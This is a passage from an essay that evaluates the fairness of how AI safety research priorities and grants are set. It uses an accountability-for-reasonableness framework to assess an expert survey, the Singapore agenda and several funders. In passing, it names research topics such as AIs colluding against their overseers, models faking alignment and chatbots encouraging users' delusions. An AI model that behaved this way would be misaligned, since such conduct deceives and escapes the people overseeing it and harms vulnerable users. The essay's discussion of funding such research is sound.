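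Almost no members of the public took part in these exercises. Civil society groups attended the Singapore meetings, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that much of the world is left out of the conversation, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI. O'Brien and colleagues suggest future workshops or public surveys. Daniels denies that the relevance condition requires stakeholders to participate. If it did, the survey would fail it and the Singapore agendas would only partly meet it.

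### Getting an omitted topic back in

Suppose a charity supports families who believe that a chatbot encouraged a relative's delusions. It wants funders to study the effects of long conversations on vulnerable users, a topic the survey doesn't include. The charity can't sensibly appeal against an average, but it could ask O'Brien and colleagues to add the topic, lower the threshold for severe harm or invite different experts.

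The survey's respondents suggested 16 further research directions, but none of these entered the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues take the suggestions as a sign that their list was incomplete, and think future respondents should be able to add topics. They welcome feedback and imagine a continuously updated version, but commit only to "explore the feasibility of such a project". They set no date and accept no duty to answer objections. The survey therefore fails on both revision and appeals. A small team can't be expected to rerun a survey for every complaint, but it could score the 16 missing topics in a short second round.

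Singapore's organizers revised their agenda 13 months after the first conference. In 2025, research on making society more resilient to AI failures was the last subsection of the section on control. In 2026 it became one of the four main areas, and Casper and colleagues explain that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This is the kind of revision A4R calls for, since the organizers changed their priorities in response to new evidence and gave their reason.

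The committee did not explain every change. The 2025 edition had a separate heading for metrology, which in AI safety means making measurements of AI risk precise and repeatable. The heading is missing from the 2026 contents page, and the summary of updates doesn't mention it. Metrology researchers can't tell from the summary whether the committee thought their work less urgent or just moved it elsewhere.

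The charity would have found its concern in the 2026 agenda. Casper and colleagues mention suicides and other serious incidents among vulnerable users, and call for trials of mental health effects and for monitoring that could identify people at risk. But the topic gained attention because of those incidents, and the published process gave families no formal way to add it to the agenda. Only the committee and conference participants commented on the drafts, so an outsider needed an invitation or a sympathetic participant to influence them. The account of the 2026 process also gives no date for a third edition.

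### Outside checks

Before launching their survey, O'Brien and colleagues consulted experts on the list of topics and tested the questions on a small group. These steps probably improved the survey, but they kept the final say and note that their own "subjective judgments" shaped the list. The machine learning conference ICML lists a version of *Expert Survey*. Conference reviewers can ask for changes before they accept a paper, but they do not usually supervise it afterwards. Neither these steps nor conference review gives an outsider the power to have the list of 15 topics corrected.

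In Singapore, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority supplied a member of the 2026 steering committee, two of the writing coordinators and much of the secretariat, so it can't serve as an independent check on the process. The participants were better placed to object if the text misrepresented them, because the organizers printed their names in it. But the participants could do nothing for a researcher or charity that the organizers had not invited.

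Enforcement can be simple for exercises of this size. O'Brien and colleagues could have given the anonymous ratings to a statistician at another institution and promised to publish her corrections. She would probably have noticed the two topics that broke their rule. The Singapore organizers could ask an outsider to check that the committee had answered each written comment.

Such checks matter more when organizers use a ranking to seek public money. In its summary of *Expert Survey*, IAPS urges Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to consider funding the most promising topics. IAPS also referred to the survey in its advice on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research. An official who relied on the published top 15 would not know that, under the stated rule, pluralistic value alignment should have been on it.

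## Which conditions do the funders of AI safety research meet?

O'Brien and colleagues meant their ranking to guide funders, but a few private grantmakers control most of the money and choose their own topics. Manifund, a website where people post grant proposals publicly, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
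|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Six others, including Manifund | $22m | $118m |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided about 72% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and they include training and policy work as well as research. Some money is counted twice because the funders also give to one another. The table leaves out AI companies' own safety teams and most government grants. Still, Coefficient is the largest funder on the list unless the errors are very large. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient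 committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, about as much as in the whole of 2025.

The funders are also less separate than they appear in the table. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz is also paying for 46% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. But different people judge the applications, so a researcher whom Coefficient turns down can get a second opinion from the Fund.

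Few people make these decisions. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Many researchers can't apply for the money at all. The six funders in Manifund's table that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient also runs open calls on particular subjects, but it finds most of its grantees itself. Researchers whom a funder never considered don't receive a refusal they could appeal.

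### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

In 2025 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 topics, which staff chose in consultation with technical advisers. Staff marked eight as favourites, such as tests of whether safeguards would hold if several AIs colluded against their overseers. They marked three others as topics for which they would set a high bar, including entirely new ways to align superintelligent systems.

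The call explains the list by describing two dangers. AI agents with roughly human abilities might develop goals that conflict with their developers' goals, and the methods that control such agents might fail once AI becomes much more capable. The call says briefly why each topic matters, but not why some have a star and others a dagger. It cites no ranking. It could not have relied on O'Brien and colleagues' survey, because they were still collecting answers in March 2025, a few weeks before applications closed.

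Open Philanthropy acknowledges that the topics are "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and are not meant to be the most important ones. A fair-minded applicant could accept this as a practical reason, since evaluators can't judge proposals they don't understand. But when one funder has more than half of the money, a topic may go unfunded because that funder hired no one familiar with it.

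Applicants first sent a 300-word summary. Staff aimed to answer within two weeks and invited promising applicants to submit a research plan, timeline and budget. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the staff member investigating a grant then argues for it in writing to a manager and senior leaders, who decide. The standard process has no panel of outside reviewers, and certain senior staff can bypass this process to recommend grants from a small pool of money. By September 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving says it approved a $10 million grant for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation.

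After a grant is approved, Coefficient normally publishes the amount, the purpose and a short rationale. But its public database is incomplete. Manifund could not find the $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organization, or the grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Coefficient had announced both in a blog post, but anyone who added up the grants in the database would get the wrong total. The process for publishing grants does not cover refusals, so outsiders can't see which topics Coefficient declined to fund.

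Coefficient Giving asked some applicants to "revise and resubmit" and kept the form open for three more months so they could try again. This gave applicants a real chance to change the outcome, but only if staff invited them to resubmit. The call's FAQ includes no way to appeal a final refusal. Researchers could propose work outside the 21 topics, but it would have lower priority.

People can report possible breaches of ethical or professional standards through EthicsPoint, an independent organization. Coefficient Giving promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* that staff who had no part in the matter will see the report. An applicant could use this channel if an evaluator had concealed a conflict of interest. The US National Institutes of Health similarly hears appeals against biased reviews, but neither process lets applicants dispute the funder's priorities, such as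 Coefficient Giving's choice of which research areas to star.

Conflicts of interest are a real possibility in such a small field. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says that many of its staff have close personal ties to organizations and communities that benefit from its grants. It adds that these ties can give staff useful information, which is plausible. But the ties also make it harder for a rejected applicant who lacks them to trust a decision that two people made in private.

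### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, runs the Alignment Project with other governments, charities and companies. AISI opened the first funding round on 30 July 2025 and gave applicants six weeks to apply. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and assessed them all for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants.

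About seven in eight applications never reached the shortlist, while more than half of the shortlisted proposals succeeded, so most rejections came at the first screening. *The Alignment Project*, the entry on the government's grants website, allowed one week for that screening. It may have taken longer, since AISI announced the grants in February 2026, three months after it had planned to notify applicants. An appeal would be most useful at this stage, when reviewers have many short applications and little time. The website entry gave applicants a deadline for questions but mentions no appeal.

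AISI's list of topics, *Our priority research areas*, is organized by academic discipline, with questions for mathematicians, economists and others. Some topics have much more detail than others, but AISI warns readers not to treat this as a sign of importance, since it largely reflects what its team and collaborators had already worked on. For further ideas, AISI recommends lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but it doesn't recommend a ranking.

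Anthropic also backs the project, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million available. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the advisory board included Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. These companies know a lot about the problem, but they have an interest in which of their products' faults researchers study. Applicants could reasonably ask how much say the backers had in choosing the research topics and the grant winners.

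The chance to reapply can partly make up for the lack of an appeal. When the government announced the first grants, it said that a second round would open, and AISI's website later gave the date as summer 2026. *The Alignment Project*, a page on AISI's website, now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Refused applicants who were waiting for the second round have probably lost that chance to reapply.

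AISI has used more outside reviewers for smaller grants. An earlier scheme offered up to £200,000 per project for protecting infrastructure and social systems that use AI. More than 150 external reviewers shortlisted 82 of over 300 applications, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and AISI funded 20 projects. Having more reviewers makes one person's enthusiasm less likely to decide the result, but it doesn't give applicants a way to contest it.

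### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The investor Jaan Tallinn has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019, and Moskovitz joined him for the main 2026 round. Part-time recommenders judge the applications. Tallinn publishes his priorities, which include speed limits, off-switches and safety specifications for AI. SFF does not present these priorities as the result of a survey or panel.

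Twelve recommenders, two of them anonymous, worked on the SFF round across the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. SFF's published estimate was that it would distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but it recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. The Freedom track received $31.22 million, compared with an estimate of $2–4 million. SFF published the recipients, the total for each track and each donor's contribution, so outsiders could see how far the results differed from the estimates.

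The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said that SFC had not facilitated some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. SFC does not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. Almost any fair-minded person would accept the objection to violence. It is less clear that they would accept the objection to inflaming debate, because it could exclude a harsh but accurate critic of an AI company.

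For disputed cases, SFC formed a panel of nine outside organizations, only four of which it has named. It asked them to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants, and later explained that the panel's opinions are not binding. One named member, the research organization FAR.AI, lists SFF among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The panel might catch mistakes, but SFC chooses which cases it sees, so rejected applicants cannot use it to appeal.

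SFF publicly reversed one decision in October 2026, withdrawing a recommended grant three days after announcing the round. It cited public statements by the researcher, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Publishing a reason is better than removing a name from a list without explanation. But a person's statements are not obviously relevant to the value of their research, and a recipient who loses a grant this way has an especially strong claim to be heard before it is withdrawn.

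### Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, held its latest general competition for AI safety research in spring 2026. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered two levels of funding, up to $1 million and $1–5 million or more, for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI. Applications closed on 17 May and decisions were due in the summer. Manifund found that by 1 November Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners and had removed the call from its website, though an archived copy survives. Schmidt Sciences may have told applicants its decisions privately, but outsiders can't yet check how well its choices match the call.

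In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. It had promised to share the grants soon but had not published a list by November. It also has no way to apply for funding for safety work. The charity in the previous section's example, which supports families harmed by chatbots, might have a project that suits the Foundation's interest in young people. But it could not apply, and it would not find out whether anyone at the Foundation had considered the subject and rejected it.

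### Grades for the five funders

These grades use the same scale as those for the rankings and rest on what is public about each funder's process.

| | Coefficient | AISI | SFF | Schmidt Sciences | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Relevance | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not reported | Not reported |
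| Revision | Partly met | Not reported | Partly met | Not reported | Not reported |
| Appeals | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Enforcement | Not reported | Partly met | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Schmidt Sciences gets partial credit for publicity because it has named the winners of earlier rounds. The relevance grades for Coefficient, AISI and SFF would be lower if the condition required the public to take part. SFF's grade for revision reflects changes it made after complaints about its process.

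No call, guidance or announcement for these programmes shows that a published ranking changed a decision. Some choices do match a ranking. For example, Coefficient starred experiments on whether models pretend to be aligned, and the evaluation of deception came third in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. But funders and experts who read the same papers could easily reach the same view independently.

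### Why funders disclose so little

*Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organization and used to run it, reports that two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding took more than 70 hours of his own time and still only outlined the reasoning. The posts produced few helpful criticisms, because much of the case rested on long conversations with experts that he could not reproduce.

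Writing a long explanation takes time that a grantmaker could spend on other grants. If a grantmaker works 1,800 hours and directs $30 million a year, an explanation that takes seventy hours uses about 4% of that year and could delay roughly $1.2 million in other grants. That would be far out of proportion to a grant of $100,000, but it would be less than 1% of the $160 million grant to Resolution. This argument supports longer explanations for larger grants and a few sentences for small ones.

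A lack of helpful criticism is a weaker reason for a funder to explain little about its decisions. Karnofsky judges openness mainly by what other people learn from it and what the funder learns in return. But Daniels thinks the people affected by a decision are owed the reasons for it, whether or not they have anything useful to say in reply.

Karnofsky also worried that a detailed account of a policy grant could help opponents prepare, and that readers might misunderstand the funder or harass its staff. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* adds that some grantees live in countries whose governments have targeted people who run charitable projects, and that others ask for privacy. It also says that Open Philanthropy nevertheless publishes almost all of its grants.

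These are good reasons to withhold some names and plans. But a funder could still publish how many proposals it rejected on each topic, and the most common reasons, without identifying anyone. AISI has already published how many applications it received, shortlisted and funded. With a breakdown by topic, readers could tell whether a neglected subject had attracted no good proposals or many that were rejected.

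### Enforcement against public and private funders

AISI is part of a government department, so British law gives outsiders some power over it. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask for information it holds, such as reviewers' scores or correspondence with the companies that back the Alignment Project. Officials can withhold personal data, confidential material and some commercial information, but the person asking can complain to an independent commissioner. The National Audit Office can examine whether a department spent its money well, but it may not question the merits of the policy. Parliament exempted the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another public funder of the project, from the Freedom of Information Act.

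A refused applicant could also seek judicial review, normally within three months, for example if AISI had ignored its own published criteria without good reason. But few researchers would pay for a court case over a grant of perhaps £200,000, and someone who only wanted a different list of topics would have little chance of winning. None of these laws requires AISI to publish reasons for every refusal or hear internal appeals. They do let outsiders find faults and sometimes force AISI to respond, so AISI partly meets the enforcement condition.

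Private foundations in the United States answer mainly to tax authorities and state attorneys general. They must list the grants they pay on a public tax return, and an attorney general can act if managers misuse charitable money. Nobody checks whether they chose topics for relevant reasons. Coefficient's grants are harder to trace through tax returns because many of those it recommends are paid from donor-advised funds, accounts that donors hold at public charities. Those charities list the grants they pay but don't have to name the donor who advised each one.

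The charities and foundations that pay Coefficient Giving's grants must also formally approve them. This gives Coefficient an outside check, but mainly on legal requirements. Coefficient says that more than 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves receive funding, and that most of the exceptions are grants that the grantee asked to cancel or postpone.

Private funders can bind themselves further. In October 2026 Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, would by default donate their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient wants to keep its funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in those companies. Manifund notes that the malaria charity describes the arrangement on its website, so at least one outside organization knows about the promise and would lose money if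 Coefficient broke it.

Usually no one can enforce a funder's promise to publish information. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, used to publish reports explaining its grants. According to Manifund, the last report covers the period to March 2024, and the public database is missing about 123 of the fund's 823 grants. The fund closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised its first quarterly report by the end of the year. If the report is late, donors can stop giving, but a researcher whom the fund has refused can only ask for it.

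## Are there good reasons to relax the conditions for AI safety research?

A funder of AI safety research could give several reasons for being held to a weaker standard than Elena's insurer. One is speed, since Coefficient Giving might not have approved a $10 million grant within 12 days if it had first needed to publish its priorities, consult the public and hear appeals. The funder could also argue that explaining some of its priorities publicly would be dangerous, that few people can judge the topics, that the research affects everyone, or that researchers it refuses can try another funder.

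### Urgency

AI companies release new models every few months, so a safety method that arrives late may protect nobody. A delay matters more when a project has a short deadline. If a two-year project starts six weeks late, it takes about 6% longer to produce its results. If researchers have six months to test a safeguard before a company releases a model, the same delay uses up nearly a quarter of their time.

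Hospitals sometimes have much less time than that. SARS, a contagious and often fatal lung disease, killed 44 people in Toronto in 2003 and infected more than 100 health workers. Bell, Hyland and colleagues (2004), in *SARS and hospital priority setting*, used A4R to evaluate one large Toronto hospital's response, drawing on more than 200 documents and interviews with 35 people. The hospital cancelled all non-emergency surgery for the first 7–10 days, and it barred visitors except on compassionate grounds. At the height of the crisis, orders from Ontario's health ministry changed almost hourly.

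Even then, the hospital regularly emailed decisions and reasons and posted them online. But patients and families did not have access to the reasons for many decisions, including the visitor policy. There was no formal way to appeal. The chief executive tried to deal with every disagreement personally, and one participant recalled having "begged, pleaded, ranted, raved". People still challenged decisions, but the most persistent people had an advantage.

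Bell and colleagues argue that the four conditions are not too demanding in a crisis. The hospital invented several sophisticated procedures during the outbreak, and they think designing these to meet the conditions would have been no harder. They also think fairness matters more when decisions involve life and death. Their evidence that the conditions are manageable is stronger for publicity, since a hospital can explain a visitor ban in a paragraph, than for appeals, since the hospital never tried a formal appeals process. Two of the researchers worked at the hospital, and only three interviewees were patients or relatives.

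Decisions about research funding are probably more like those made later in the outbreak, when the hospital was reopening and had to choose which postponed operations to do first. Managers divided operating time among surgical divisions, and one surgeon objected that they should have allocated it by patients' needs. That decision could probably have waited a day or two for someone to consider the objection.

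Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) launched its first call for COVID-19 research proposals on 4 February 2020, 12 days after a vaccine researcher emailed to ask for money. Chinnery, Pearce and colleagues (2021), writing from inside the MRC in *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*, report that they were told to say nothing before that date, because an announcement on 31 January, the day Britain left the European Union, might have looked like a distraction. A later call, which aimed to reach decisions within 10 days, drew about 650 applications and led to 52 awards. Expert panels still met every week to review the applications.

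The MRC's parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), had more trouble with a broader call covering the pandemic's social and economic effects. For an outside review commissioned by UKRI, *Process review of UKRI's research and innovation response to COVID-19*, Kolarz, Arnold and colleagues (2021) surveyed award winners. Across all the COVID-19 calls, UKRI missed its six-week target in more than half the cases. The number of applications overwhelmed staff and reviewers. UKRI also had to ask the Treasury for permission to move money into the programme. It finished its request on 23 July 2020 and got an answer on 28 September, and the wait probably held up more than 100 provisionally successful applications.

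Neither cause involves publishing reasons or hearing appeals. Peer review did add to the burden, but A4R doesn't require it. Some foreign funders skipped peer review for small, urgent awards, and a funder could do the same and still explain its choices.

Poor priority setting can also waste time. Kolarz and colleagues found that UKRI sped up its usual processes without simplifying them much. As the list of topics grew, UKRI did not systematically decide which ones needed answers soonest, and it did not introduce a special scheme for projects of three to six months until January 2021. The MRC had to issue a special call for research on why COVID-19 was hitting ethnic minorities harder, because few researchers had applied to study it. Asking more people which questions were most urgent might have exposed both problems earlier, but we can't know.

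Public involvement can continue during a crisis, but organizers easily drop it. The Health Research Authority's *Public involvement in a pandemic* reports that a fast-track service cut the average review time for COVID-19 studies by 90%, while a matching service helped researchers involve the public. But *Adapting research ethics for global health crises*, an analysis of pandemic research guidelines, found that the guidelines mentioned public engagement less often than basic standards such as informed consent.

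Urgency is therefore a good reason to reorder the steps, but not to omit them. *Lessons learnt from developing and applying research priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Antonio, Alobo and colleagues, 2024) recommends assembling experts before the next outbreak so that priorities can be set quickly but carefully. An AI safety funder could also recruit its reviewers in advance. In an emergency, it could pay first and publish its reasons within a month. Appeals need not delay grants either. A $40 million programme could award $38 million immediately and keep $2 million for topics or applicants whose appeals succeed. However, an appeal could not recover money the funder had already spent on a bad project.

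### Secrecy

Elena's insurer could publish its reasons without helping anyone commit a crime. But a funder might prioritize research on AI model theft because it knows of a particular weakness in how companies store their models, and a full explanation would help thieves. The publicity condition, as usually worded, makes no exception for such cases.

The funder can usually give its reason without the dangerous detail. It could write that current defences would not stop a well-funded attacker and that few others pay for this research, without saying which defence fails. O'Brien and colleagues ranked tests of whether AI can help with biological and other weapons second in their survey, and readers can understand why without knowing how to make a weapon.

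If even a general statement would reveal too much, the funder can show its full reasons to a trusted person who took no part in the decision. Rost (2026) makes a similar point in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* about COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer treats the method as a trade secret, but a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. A funder's reasons should be easier to check, since they are probably a few pages of argument.

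British officials handled commercial secrets similarly when choosing drugs for COVID-19 trials. Lamb, Sharma and Pascal, in *Therapeutics Advisory Panel for Pandemic (TAPP) Operating Model*, describe how a future panel could do the same. Anyone could propose a drug through an open portal, and the secretariat would publish the panel's membership. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements, declare their interests at each meeting and stay out of decisions in which they had a conflict. But the briefs and records of decisions would be confidential, so outsiders might learn which drugs the panel had recommended without learning why. The people who read the secrets would also make the recommendations, whereas A4R would require someone from outside to read them.

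That reader should be able to make the funder publish any reason it withheld only because it was embarrassing. The funder should also say how often it has withheld its reasons. Most people would believe that two topics out of 21 are too sensitive to explain, but they would have good reason to doubt the same claim about all 21.

This arrangement only partly meets the publicity condition, because researchers who lose out would still have to trust the reader. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests substitutes for cases in which nobody can explain each decision an AI system makes, including published principles, short plain-language letters when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. A funder that keeps secrets could offer all of these.

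### Expertise

Most people can't tell whether a method for inspecting a small AI model would also work on a large one. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* relies on expert reviewers to judge the reasons for excluding genetic data, and at one point it refers to "fair-minded experts". This is a much smaller group than the fair-minded people in Daniels and Sabin's condition.

But a ranking also depends on questions that experts can't answer from technical knowledge. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. Experts estimate that a study of injuries from chatbots has a 60% chance of preventing 50 deaths, an expected benefit of 30 lives. They think a method for detecting deception has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, an expected benefit of 100 lives. Someone who only adds up expected lives will choose the detection method,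 but someone who gives priority to people whom AI is already harming may choose the chatbot study. Experts can't show that this second choice is a mistake by explaining how AI models work.

The funder can therefore ask experts for the estimates and let a broader group decide how much each consideration should count. That group should set its weights before it sees the scores, because priority-setting exercises in health have shown that changing the weights can reverse a ranking.

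The technical scores can be hard to separate from the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate a topic's importance, the answers combined forecasts about AI with a particular definition of severe harm. Narrower questions would help, such as how likely a project is to succeed, whom it would protect and how soon. Experts will still disagree about the forecasts, so the funder should publish the range of estimates as well as the average.

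Experts may also overrate ideas they know well. In Lamb and colleagues' model, groups of specialists advise a broader panel, and a panel member from outside the speciality chairs each group. This is a sensible way to get technical advice without letting specialists control the result. But the panel consists of senior scientists, so it would still need other people to help set the weights.

### When everyone is affected

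Elena's insurer has a list of its members, but AI safety research could affect everyone alive and many people not yet born. A funder might therefore say that it has no particular group to consult.

How much this matters depends on who is setting the priorities. *Exploring the ethics of global health research priority-setting* notes that some questions about who should lead and take part may apply only at certain levels, such as the global level or that of a single funder. An agenda presented as global needs contributors from much of the world, but a small foundation may not need them to publish its own priorities.

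A small panel can also represent a large public. The foundation could choose 24 adults by lottery, pay them for a weekend, let them question experts who disagree, and ask them to set the weights. Daniels doubts that lay committee members represent anybody, and a lottery answers only part of his objection. It would prevent the foundation from filling the panel with its friends, but the members would still be unelected.

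Small panels tend to miss small groups. If 10% of the population has some relevant experience, a random panel of 24 has about an 8% chance of including none of them. If only 1% has it, the chance rises to 79%. The foundation should therefore also invite people whom AI puts at unusual risk, such as families of people who became delusional after long conversations with a chatbot. These people are easy enough to find, and they have a stronger claim than the average person to be heard because they would suffer first if the research came too late.

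Consulting the public about research priorities need not take long. ODAP's *Involving the public in every step* describes an online consultation run by a British platform for outbreak data, which received 216 complete responses in just over five weeks, between 3 March and 8 April 2022. The team and other researchers supplied the questions, although respondents could suggest more. Because people who volunteer for an online survey are not a random sample, this kind of consultation is better for finding missing topics than for measuring public opinion.

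Asking a language model to imagine the public's objections would be even faster. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) distinguish this from actual discussion with the people affected. They also cite evidence that current simulations don't represent people well enough on contested ethical questions. A simulation might help staff prepare for a panel, but it doesn't give the people affected a say.

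Good consultation also doesn't settle whether a private foundation should have so much influence. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they can't replace rules made by the public. Similarly, a citizens' panel would do more for the fairness of a foundation's decisions than for their legitimacy.

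### Other funders

A researcher turned down by one funder can apply to another, and a field with many funders is less likely to overlook an unusual idea. *Lessons learned from the conduct of inpatient clinical trials in a pandemic* mentions the concern that setting priorities nationally could stifle innovation.

Having several funders protects good ideas only if the funders make different mistakes. Suppose each of four funders has a 50% chance of missing a good idea. The chance that all four miss it is about 6% if they judge independently, but still 50% if they all rely on the same advisers and reach the same conclusions. AI safety funders share some of their donors, and Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the money, so many researchers who are refused funding have few other places to apply.

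Having many decision-makers can cause problems of its own. According to *Formal and informal science advice in emergencies*, there was a strong risk early in the COVID-19 pandemic that too many trials would start for any of them to recruit enough patients to give a convincing answer. *An ethics framework for consolidating and prioritizing COVID-19 clinical trials* (2021) adds that most research review bodies were not designed to stop weaker studies from displacing better ones. In a survey of 60 American research centres, 87% had set up a committee to check whether COVID-19 studies were feasible, but only 23% had one for setting priorities.

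*Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports that Britain did more than other countries to concentrate on a few studies, including RECOVERY, a large trial of treatments for hospital patients. But this made it much more harmful for a study to be left off the priority list. *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK* describes how the national research network stopped setting up hospital sites for studies that were not COVID-19 priorities. A cancer researcher affected by that decision could not switch to another national health service, so she had an especially strong claim to be given reasons and a chance to appeal.

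The argument from other funders therefore works for a small funder in a varied field, because others can correct its mistakes, but not for a funder that dominates the field. GloPID-R points out that decision-makers also have an ethical responsibility to consider what others are doing or planning. They can do this properly only if funders publish the topics they turn down as well as the grants they make.

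### Effort in proportion to the stakes

A funder could use WHO's principle of proportional effort, which Millum and colleagues summarize, to support any of the arguments above. It would be silly to hold a citizens' panel over a $50,000 grant, especially if the applicant could easily find the money elsewhere.

But the same principle can require a funder to do more. Funders often justify spending on AI safety by saying that AI could cause a catastrophe. If they are right, choosing the wrong research could have extremely serious consequences, so funders who cite these stakes when they ask for money must also take them into account when someone asks for their reasons.

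Still, not every decision in the field needs an elaborate process. The need depends on how much difference the choice makes. When two projects are almost equally promising, it matters little which comes first, even if both address a catastrophic risk. A dominant funder's decision about whether to support an entire area of research matters much more, because nobody else may be able to replace its money.

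As a rough illustration, suppose funders spent 1% of their budgets on meeting the four conditions. A $40 million programme would have $400,000, which could pay for outside reviewers, a small public panel and an appeals process. A funder that gives away $1 billion a year would have $10 million, and would struggle to claim that it couldn't afford to explain its priorities.

### An illustration: a six-week ranking

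A hypothetical small fund has $2 million for AI safety research and expects to support two topics. It gives itself six weeks to produce an advisory ranking for its board. It has already recruited 15 experts and a panel of 12 other people, eight chosen by lottery and four nominated by groups representing people harmed by AI.

| Week | What happens | What the fund publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can suggest a topic through an online form | The budget, timetable, draft list of topics, criteria, and the names and interests of everyone involved |
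| 2 | The 12 panel members meet for two evenings and set the weights | The weights, the panel's reasons and any minority view |
| 3 | The experts score the topics separately, skipping any they work on, and give a sentence of explanation for each score | The provisional ranking, with all the scores and explanations |
| 4–5 | Anyone can appeal during a 14-day window | Each appeal, with personal details removed |
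| 6 | The experts rescore topics where necessary, and two outside checkers review the process | The final ranking, a reply to every appeal, a list of changes and the checkers' report |

The panel gives a weight of 50% to the harm the research could prevent, 30% to the chance of progress with the available money, and 20% to how little other funders are doing. The fund's provisional top three, with scores out of 10, are:

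| Topic | Harm prevented | Chance of progress | Neglect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.9 |
| Preventing theft of AI models | 9 | 3 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Effects of long chatbot conversations | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |

A charity for families harmed by chatbots appeals, showing that a group of hospitals has agreed to share anonymized records. The experts had not known this, so they raise the third topic's score for chance of progress from 7 to 8. This brings its total to 6.6 and moves it into second place.

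A security researcher also appeals, arguing that preventing harm should count for more. With weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, theft of AI models would return to second place, by 6.9 to 6.5. The panel considers his argument but keeps its weights because it wants the fund to favour work that $2 million can advance. The fund publishes his argument, the panel's answer and the alternative ranking, so the board can see how much the ranking depends on the weights.

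One expert's explanation describes a weakness that thieves could exploit, so the fund publishes a general version. It shows the original to one of the checkers, who has signed a confidentiality agreement and confirms that the two versions are consistent.

The checkers are a university statistician and a retired ombudsman. Neither has applied to the fund or helped make the ranking. They recalculate the totals, check that conflicted experts skipped their own topics, and read every appeal and reply. They can order the fund to correct a mistake or rescore a topic, but they can't choose the winners. A community foundation holds the $2 million and has agreed in writing not to release it until the checkers sign their report.

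The whole exercise costs $32,000, or 1.6% of the budget: $6,000 for the panel, $9,000 for the experts, $5,000 for the checkers and $12,000 for staff time. The fund promises to repeat it in a year, or sooner if new evidence affects one of its top topics.

The board then decides separately which proposals to fund. It funds research on detecting deception. None of the proposals about chatbot conversations is good enough, so it gives the rest of the money to a project on preventing theft. It publishes a half-page explanation and tells the charity what a stronger proposal would need.
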